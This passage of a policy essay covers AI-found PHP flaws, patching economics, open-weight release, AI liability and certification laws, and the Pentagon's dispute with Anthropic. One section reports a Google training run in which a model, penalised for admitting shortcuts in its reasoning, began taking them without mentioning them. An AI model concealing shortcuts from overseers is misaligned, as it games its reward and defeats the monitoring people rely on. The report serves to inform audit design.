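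Later descriptions are more alarming. The headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), published on 4 November, describes the exploit as ravaging servers, and Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) called the flaws "widely exploited" two weeks later. Attackers had evidently moved beyond decoys, but "widely exploited" can mean that they tried many servers or that they got into many. PHP's developers then had to patch seven more critical flaws. Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that one of them resulted from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix.

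As far as anyone has reported, defenders using AI understood the danger before attackers did, which supports the claim that benign systems can help contain malicious ones. But most of the trouble came from choosing between three unattractive repairs, keeping the secret, and updating millions of servers, and the AI tools did none of these.

### Prizes and early access for defenders

Governments and AI companies have tried to speed up defensive work by paying for it. The American military's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11.

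Team Atlanta won $4 million for first place, Trail of Bits won $3 million for second, and the security company Theori won $1.5 million for third. A year later, Trail of Bits was among the firms whose audits found the PHP flaws, although that does not show that the prize caused the discovery.

McGinnis rejected prizes for friendly AI because nobody could define the winning condition. Software repair suits a prize much better because judges can check whether the planted flaw is gone and the program still works. But DARPA's contest rewarded people for building repair tools, and somebody still has to pay to run them on old code year after year. DARPA also had the finalists publish their systems, so an attacker can use just the part that finds flaws.

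AI companies have given defenders a temporary advantage by letting them use strong models first. The privileged access to Mythos Preview that Dodge and Hochberg criticised was part of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. It verifies security professionals' identities before giving them fuller access to OpenAI's models for defensive work.

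Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up repairs, but it does not show how much these programmes contributed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports figures that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave in early November. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, and some large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as one would expect if defenders were finding new flaws first. The lack of an observed rise is weak evidence, however, because an attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret.

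### Who finds the flaw first

Finding flaws before attackers do helps defenders only if both tend to find the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its developers repair 50. If attackers' tools would have found those same 50, the attackers find nothing. If attackers instead find 10 of the original 100 at random, about five will still be unrepaired, and one may be enough for an attack.

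In the PHP case, several groups separately found the same two flaws, so AI-assisted searches seem to overlap a good deal, at least for the most serious flaws. But PHP's developers patched seven more within a month, which suggests that the supply of flaws was not close to running out.

Overlap also means defenders have limited time, because a flaw that several of them can find will soon be found by attackers too. PHP's developers released the fixes 71 days after Calif's report. If the auditors used a brand-new frontier model, and open-weight models were 93 days behind, as Raschka later measured, an open-weight model could have found the flaws about three weeks after the fixes came out. If the auditors' model was already a month old, attackers could have found the flaws before the fixes were ready.

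The deadline may become harder to meet. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no planted flaw. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If the 93-day lag holds, open-weight models could match this performance by about March 2027.

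### How fast users install fixes

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks was new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easier to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. Most of the victims could therefore have protected themselves by installing existing fixes or closing forgotten accounts and connections, without needing a better AI model than the attackers had.

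Many systems never get a fix. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them disclosed a version too old to receive updates. The security firm Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

The table shows how much this matters. It combines two possible shares of systems that never install a fix, one based on the Cisco Talos estimate, with invented patching speeds for the rest.

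| Never install the fix | Time for half of the rest to install it | Vulnerable after 5 days | Vulnerable after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days | 95% | 63% |
| 50% | 3 days | 66% | 50% |
| 10% | 30 days | 90% | 33% |
| 10% | 3 days | 38% | 10% |

Installing fixes faster helps most against attackers who are ready within five days. After two months, the number of abandoned systems matters more. A benign AI system that finds flaws sooner does not change any of these figures unless it also helps people install the fixes.

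Installing fixes quickly is also risky. Johnson reports that a series of American computer outages in November appeared to result partly from organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found. A hospital that updates its systems within hours has less time to check that the update won't disable them.

Defenders have to worry about such accidents more than attackers do. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker can move on to another target, but a defender's agent that makes the same mistake causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

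Security may improve in the longer term. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, is among those who compare the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears the undergrowth. Organisations that finally replace their neglected systems should be harder to attack. This gives some support to the argument for steering, but even if the benign side eventually wins, there may be many victims first.

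### Who pays for maintenance

A week before the PHP emergency, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) described the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, and warned that the risk of attacks would grow unless businesses helped fund their work. After the emergency, the PHP Foundation repeated the appeal for funding to companies that depend on PHP.

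Companies have little reason to pay for a repair they will get for free. Suppose better maintenance costs $1 million a year and saves each of 1,000 companies $10,000. Together they would save $10 million, but no single company would gain by paying for it alone. Governments can solve this with grants or by requiring large users to contribute. Either would be a clear case of steering, and would work even if no malicious actor complied.

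Money alone would not have solved everything at PHP. The foundation called the two-year delay "a structural failure" and blamed both a lack of resources and the way the security team made decisions. The team worked by consensus and was afraid of choosing the wrong fix. The foundation now expects disputes like this to reach its leaders much sooner.

Organisations that use software are also reluctant to spend. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find old weaknesses, and calls for urgent investment in resilience. A company that delays an upgrade saves money now, but its customers bear much of the harm if someone steals their data. In Japan, four of the October breaches each affected more than 10 million people.

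### Why biology is harder to defend

Software is unusually favourable to defenders because once developers have written a fix, they can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. When a new virus infects people, scientists have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The first widely tested Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast, and most of the world waited longer. A 93-day head start would therefore be much less useful against a pandemic than it was for PHP.

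Some biological defences can be ready before anyone knows what the threat is. Better ventilation, stocks of protective masks and sewage monitoring would help against many diseases, including natural ones. A government can pay for all of these without identifying any malicious developers.

Biology is also harder for attackers, because they have to do physical work that no model can do for them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps with that work by randomly assigning 153 novices in a real laboratory to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed a core set of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

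This is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers' best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.6. Models have also improved greatly since then, and the participants were novices, so the trial does not show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training.

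Prevention matters more in biology than in cybersecurity. Hackers need only a computer, so there are few places to stop them, but defenders can repair the damage fairly quickly. Someone making a pathogen is easier to stop beforehand, and responding to an outbreak may take months. Containment by benign systems is therefore a reasonable plan for much of cybersecurity, even though it worked imperfectly in 2026. Relying on it for engineered pandemics without measures such as DNA screening would be reckless.

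### The case for openness

Open models help defenders as well as attackers. A bank or hospital can run one on its own computers to examine confidential code without sending it to an AI company. A volunteer who maintains small but widely used software can use an open model even if they do not qualify for an access programme or it does not cover their country. Independent researchers can study an open model directly instead of relying on what its developer discloses.

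The benefit depends on which defenders use the model. An organisation that has not installed a two-year-old fix is unlikely to run an AI audit of its systems, so open weights do little for the weakest targets. But a maintainer who finds a flaw in PHP can protect millions of websites that install updates, including many whose owners know nothing about security. Giving strong models to a few thousand maintainers would therefore provide much of the benefit. The access programmes try to do this without requiring anyone to publish the weights.

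That is an argument for widening access before publishing a model, rather than never publishing it. Open models will eventually reach the same level, so withholding one model forever protects people only from that model and denies defenders a tool they could have used cheaply.

### Incentives for safer open release

A developer could give software maintainers access to a new model for several months and publish the weights only after they had fixed the most serious flaws it found. Governments could encourage this by offering research grants or computing time to developers that agree to wait. Developers would lose some users and prestige by waiting, so the reward would have to make up for that.

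Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) found that removing material related to biological weapons from a model's training data made it much harder to retrain the model to help with such weapons, with little loss of ability elsewhere. The model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. This method suits biology better than hacking, because the skills needed to attack software are largely the same as those needed to write and repair it.

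Developers have to build in such protections before release, because they cannot add them to copies people have already downloaded. A government that wants safer open models therefore has to reward testing and careful training in advance. Fining a developer after a disaster might deter others, but it would leave the model in circulation.

American incentives would currently have limited reach, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. If an American company delayed its release for three months, attackers could use a stronger Chinese model. Subsidies for American open models could make matters worse if they produced a stronger model without better safeguards.

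The United States may have some leverage because Chinese models are popular with American companies. Instead of excluding all Chinese models from sensitive work, as the House chairs propose, it could admit those that pass specified safety tests. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to make their published models safer, which would benefit every country where people download them. The offer would not address the chairs' concern about dependence on China, and it might fail if the developers earn little from American users, who can run the models for free.

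## Liability protection and government contracts as rewards for safety

Besides giving grants, a government can reward safe developers by protecting them from lawsuits or buying their products. Either way, somebody has to decide which systems are safe enough to qualify. McGinnis avoided prizes because he thought nobody could yet make that decision for friendly AI. Legislatures have since tried to create a process for deciding.

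### Scherer's two levels of liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed an agency that would test AI systems and certify the safe ones. The agency could not ban uncertified systems, but companies that sold them would face stricter liability if the systems hurt someone.

A victim harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning that a company failed to take reasonable care in designing, making or operating the system. For an uncertified system, liability would be strict, so the victim would only have to prove that the system caused the harm. The victim could also collect the full amount from any company that developed, distributed, sold or operated the system, and that company would then have to sue the others for their shares.

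This gives customers a reason to care about certification. Suppose a hospital buys an uncertified diagnostic system from a start-up, and the system causes $2 million of harm to a patient. If the start-up is bankrupt, the hospital has to pay the whole $2 million. A hospital that knows this will probably insist on a certified system, so a start-up that wants hospital customers will need a certificate even if it has no assets to lose in a lawsuit.

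To get a certificate, a company would have to give the agency its source code and test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. The agency could certify a system for some uses only and approve new versions through a faster process. Testing before certification would be exempt from strict liability if the company kept the system in a closed environment, such as computers with no network connection.

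Scherer wanted an agency to judge safety because courts see only the cases that victims bring. A jury might hear about one disastrous investment by an AI system without learning that the customer made money overall. Lawyers can also usually find an expert who will support their side. But he admits that an agency may struggle to hire specialists because companies pay them more, and that experts on today's AI may misjudge future systems.

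Changes after certification are a further difficulty, because a court would have to work out when a system stopped matching its certified version. Strict liability would apply from that point on. The agency could also remove protection from a company that sold the system without a licence forbidding sellers to modify it, a condition that would suit a sealed product but not an open-weight model.

### What a certificate is worth

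Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing $500 million in damage. Under strict liability, a developer with enough money to cover the damage has an expected bill of $10 million. Suppose that victims of a certified system must instead prove negligence, and can do so only half the time. Certification then halves the expected bill, so it is worth $5 million to the developer. The developer will apply if the fee, the tests and any changes to the product cost less than that.

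Whether the public gains depends on how certification affects the risk.

| Developer's position | Expected damage | Developer pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertified | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Certified, same risk | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Certified, half the risk | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Certified, same risk, full immunity | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |

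If certification does not reduce the risk, the developer saves $5 million at the victims' expense, and its spending on the certificate buys no safety. If certification halves the risk, it benefits society as long as it costs less than the $5 million of damage it prevents. Victims still bear $2.5 million in losses that they would have recovered from an uncertified developer, though they might prefer a lower risk of injury to full compensation.

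The discount can also discourage developers from doing more than the certificate requires. Suppose an extra precaution costs $3 million and would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. An uncertified developer would save $5 million in expected damages by taking it. A certified developer that expects to pay for only half the damage would save $2.5 million, so it would skip the precaution. Scherer's design partly corrects this because a court could still find the developer negligent for skipping such a cheap precaution, which full immunity would prevent.

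A solvent developer under strict liability already has good reason to take worthwhile precautions. Certification therefore adds most when developers misjudge the risk or do not know which precautions work. An agency that has tested dozens of systems may know about failures that no single company has seen.

### Developers with nothing to lose

The discount is worth much less to a developer that could not pay the damages, and nothing to one with no assets. A company with $1 million in assets and no insurance can lose at most $1 million, so a 2% risk of a $500 million disaster gives it an expected liability of only $20,000. A discount that halves this saves it $10,000, far less than a serious safety test would cost. This is the problem Shavell identified, and it weakens a reward based on liability as much as it weakens liability itself.

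Liability protection is worth nothing to a developer outside the court's reach. An American court can order a foreign company to pay, but if the company has no assets in the United States, the victim needs courts in the company's own country to enforce the order. Someone who publishes a model anonymously is even harder to sue.

Scherer's rule could still influence some of these developers through their customers. An American company that used an uncertified Chinese model could be liable for all the harm the model caused, so it might demand a certificate or switch to another model. A criminal who downloads the same model does not worry about liability. Malicious developers do not need customers with money to lose in a lawsuit, and someone who already risks prison for an attack will not change plans to owe less in damages.

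Scherer would also set up a fund to pay victims when every company responsible for a certified system is insolvent. The fund would not cover uncertified systems, so people harmed by the least responsible developers might get nothing. Covering these victims too would be fairer, but it would not deter anyone. Compulsory insurance would do more to deter a reckless start-up, which would have to pay a premium before anything went wrong, but a malicious developer would not buy it.

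### How California dropped its safe harbour

California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, started as a version of Scherer's idea that was more generous to companies. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI systems. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which analyses the March 2025 text, a certificate would have protected companies from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage unless their misconduct was intentional. Under Scherer's proposal, certified companies would still have been liable for negligence.

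Academics and other experts who supported the bill argued that AI was changing too fast for traditional agencies, and that independent specialists could set strong standards without slowing innovation. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed a predictable framework that avoided heavy-handed regulation. It also urged lawmakers not to decide too early what the rules should be or who should judge whether companies were making a good-faith effort.

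The committee worried about a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars onto the streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The bill would also have given companies a reason not to look for problems, since evidence that they knew of a danger could help prove intent.

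In April 2025 McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but a victim could rebut this with evidence. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the bill stalled in another committee that May and that senators revived it in January 2026. By June the bill would have created a state commission to set safety standards, but it no longer included the presumption for developers. Legislators later dropped the commission too, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September.

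The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

This is a very small reward. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original bill, had pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. Suppose a developer facing an ordinary negligence claim expects a 50% chance of losing, and a good audit reduces that to 45%. With the same $10 million of expected damage, the audit would be worth $500,000, while complete immunity would have been worth $5 million.

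A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether developers will volunteer. They might do so for other reasons, since the Senate committee thought a certificate could be valuable simply because customers and government purchasing officers trusted it.

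### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a voluntary code in Europe

Illinois decided to require audits instead of rewarding them. Its law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must also have annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

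The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) summarises what an Illinois auditor must report, including any significant departure from the law's requirements, the quality of the company's internal controls, and the auditors' conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the company must publish a summary.

This kind of audit mainly checks whether a company follows the law and its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Publishing the plan reduces this problem a little, because researchers and customers can compare it with other companies' plans. The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. It spares start-ups the cost of an audit, but also exempts a small company that adapts a powerful open-weight model.

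OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models, and for the power to block or reverse the release of any that failed. That month two members of Congress published a draft bill that would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year.

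The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them, and developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these requirements. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply. The Commission has promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

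A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them, and it can expect more questions. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. If signing reduced its chance of the maximum fine from 2% to 1%, signing would save it an expected €6 million.

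| Scheme | Who takes part | What a developer gains | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's proposal | Volunteers | Liability only for negligence | Government agency |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Volunteers | Immunity except for intentional misconduct | Private certifiers |
| SB 813 as enacted | Volunteers | Evidence that may help in court | Private auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | No special legal protection | Private auditors |
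| EU code of practice | Volunteers | An easier way to show compliance | European Commission |

The European and Scherer schemes make volunteering attractive by imposing a burden on companies that do not volunteer. California's final law imposes no such burden, so its incentive is weak. A government that wants to steer developers by offering protection from legal rules therefore needs those rules to be strong, and must be able to enforce them against companies that do not volunteer.

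### Who decides what counts as benign

Auditors can answer narrow questions fairly reliably. When American Airlines let other airlines use its booking system, an audit found that the system listed American's own flights first even when they were longer or cost more. Anyone could check this against the timetable and fares. It is much harder to predict whether an AI system will avoid harming people, because that includes how it will behave in situations nobody has tested.

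Legislators tend to define safety standards in vague terms. The original SB 813 asked whether a developer had exercised "heightened care" and whether a certifier's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill had no objective criteria for such terms. Vague standards leave the certifier to decide what is safe enough, but precise ones, though they tell developers exactly what to do, may reward the wrong thing or become outdated within months.

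Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, although business groups told California legislators that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and lacked such standards. In August 2026 the software industry group BSA called California's designation scheme premature and warned that it could favour particular testing methods before anyone knew which worked best. This is a reasonable objection to fixing the methods in law, but a weaker one to auditing itself, since auditors will not develop good methods without practice.

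Certifiers also get their income from the companies they judge. The Senate committee feared that they would compete for clients by lowering their standards. SB 813 as enacted lets an auditor charge the company market rates but forbids payment that depends on the result. This stops a company from paying extra for a good report, but an auditor that earns $2 million a year from a client may still lose that client if it gives a bad one.

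Paying auditors from a common pool would reduce that pressure, because a developer could not punish a critical auditor by withholding its fee. Anthropic suggested pooled or government funding in its June 2026 policy framework. The state could also assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them.

Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, hoped to become a certifier itself. It told the Senate committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. Fathom may have sincerely believed in the scheme, and people who know how to test AI are the most likely to propose testing it. But it would also have profited from a law that made its certificates valuable.

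Large developers could similarly capture the process, because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models. The final version of SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Business groups had complained that the original bill gave industry too little say. Standards written without these companies would be less practical, but relying on the companies could produce standards that their products already meet. Laufer and colleagues showed that a standard slightly below current practice can even make products less safe.

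The cost of certification also favours large companies. A $2 million certificate is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but it is a fifth of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. Under Scherer's proposal, a start-up that did not pay would face strict liability. Some start-ups would probably leave the market, even if their products were safer than their larger rivals'.

### When a reward improves only appearances

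*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google reported that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved.

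A certification scheme could affect companies in a similar way. If certifiers lower a company's score for every safety problem they find in its records, the company could improve its score by fixing the problems, but it would be cheaper to test less or stop recording the results. Unlike a model in training, however, a company has employees who might expose it, and auditors can run their own tests instead of relying on its documents. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding how to design an audit than whether to have one.

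Aviation regulators deal with this problem by rewarding disclosure. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI safe harbour could similarly protect developers that report and repair dangerous failures, rather than those that merely hold a certificate. Scherer borrowed a different idea from aviation. His proposed agency would have to publish a report on what went wrong whenever a victim won a negligence case over the design of a certified system.

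### The Pentagon's terms

A government can also reward safety as a customer, for example by buying only from developers that pass certain tests. But officials may want an AI system to do things its developer considers unsafe. The US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic had such a disagreement in 2026.

The department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them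 and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

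Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and stop the government from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and again offered to help the department switch suppliers.

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. In March the department ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

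### Two courts, two answers

The department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different statutes. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it therefore had to challenge the two labels in separate courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had misused the first statute. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

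Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating with the company afterwards. But she also said the department was free to choose any AI supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had stressed that Anthropic could not alter a model once the military was using it. That does not fully answer Katsas's concern, because a supplier could still train the next version differently.

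In April, the same court had refused to suspend the label. MeriTalk reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of interfering with military purchasing during a war.

The September decision lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not agreed to a rehearing by 20 November, but Morse expected it to, because it had overturned panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,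 2026).

### A buyer that wants fewer restrictions

The department has a serious argument. Voters can remove a government, and courts and Congress can restrain it, but nobody elected Anthropic. Soldiers who depend on an AI system need to know that its supplier will not object to a lawful mission during a war. The clause also leaves Congress free to ban any use it considers dangerous. Someone who approves of Anthropic's two limits might not approve of a company that refused to help defend an ally.

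Anthropic also has a strong case. It knows more than its customers about how its models fail, and a manufacturer that thinks its product is unreliable for some purpose should say so. The department had accepted the limits for months and granted the company a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force. Amodei's point about surveillance is harder to dismiss than the department suggests, because "lawful" is a weak limit where the law does not yet address what the technology can do.

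The size of the penalty matters as much as the terms. If the department had only switched suppliers, Anthropic would have lost a contract worth up to $100 million a year. A ban on doing business with any defence contractor threatened far more, since many large American companies do some work for the military. A developer might accept losing $100 million to keep a safety limit but drop the limit to avoid losing $1 billion. Competitors watching the dispute would also learn that it is safer not to mention what their models cannot do reliably, which is the kind of concealment good audits are meant to prevent.

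This is a problem for the argument for steering, which relies on governments to reward benign systems. A benign system is supposed to be safe even in a user's hands, and here the user was the government. The "any lawful use" clause rewards suppliers that place fewer restrictions on how their models are used, while SB 813 and the EU code try to reward the opposite. One dispute does not show that governments generally prefer unrestricted AI, and even the Pentagon presumably wants models that do not attack the wrong target. But a developer that sells to several governments may face conflicting incentives, and the largest customer may have the most influence.

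Congress could pass a law that either permits the two disputed uses or limits them for every supplier. A company could then no longer win a military contract by offering to drop a safeguard that its rivals kept. The law would also spare the department from having to accept a private company's veto and Anthropic from having to enforce a limit it cannot monitor.
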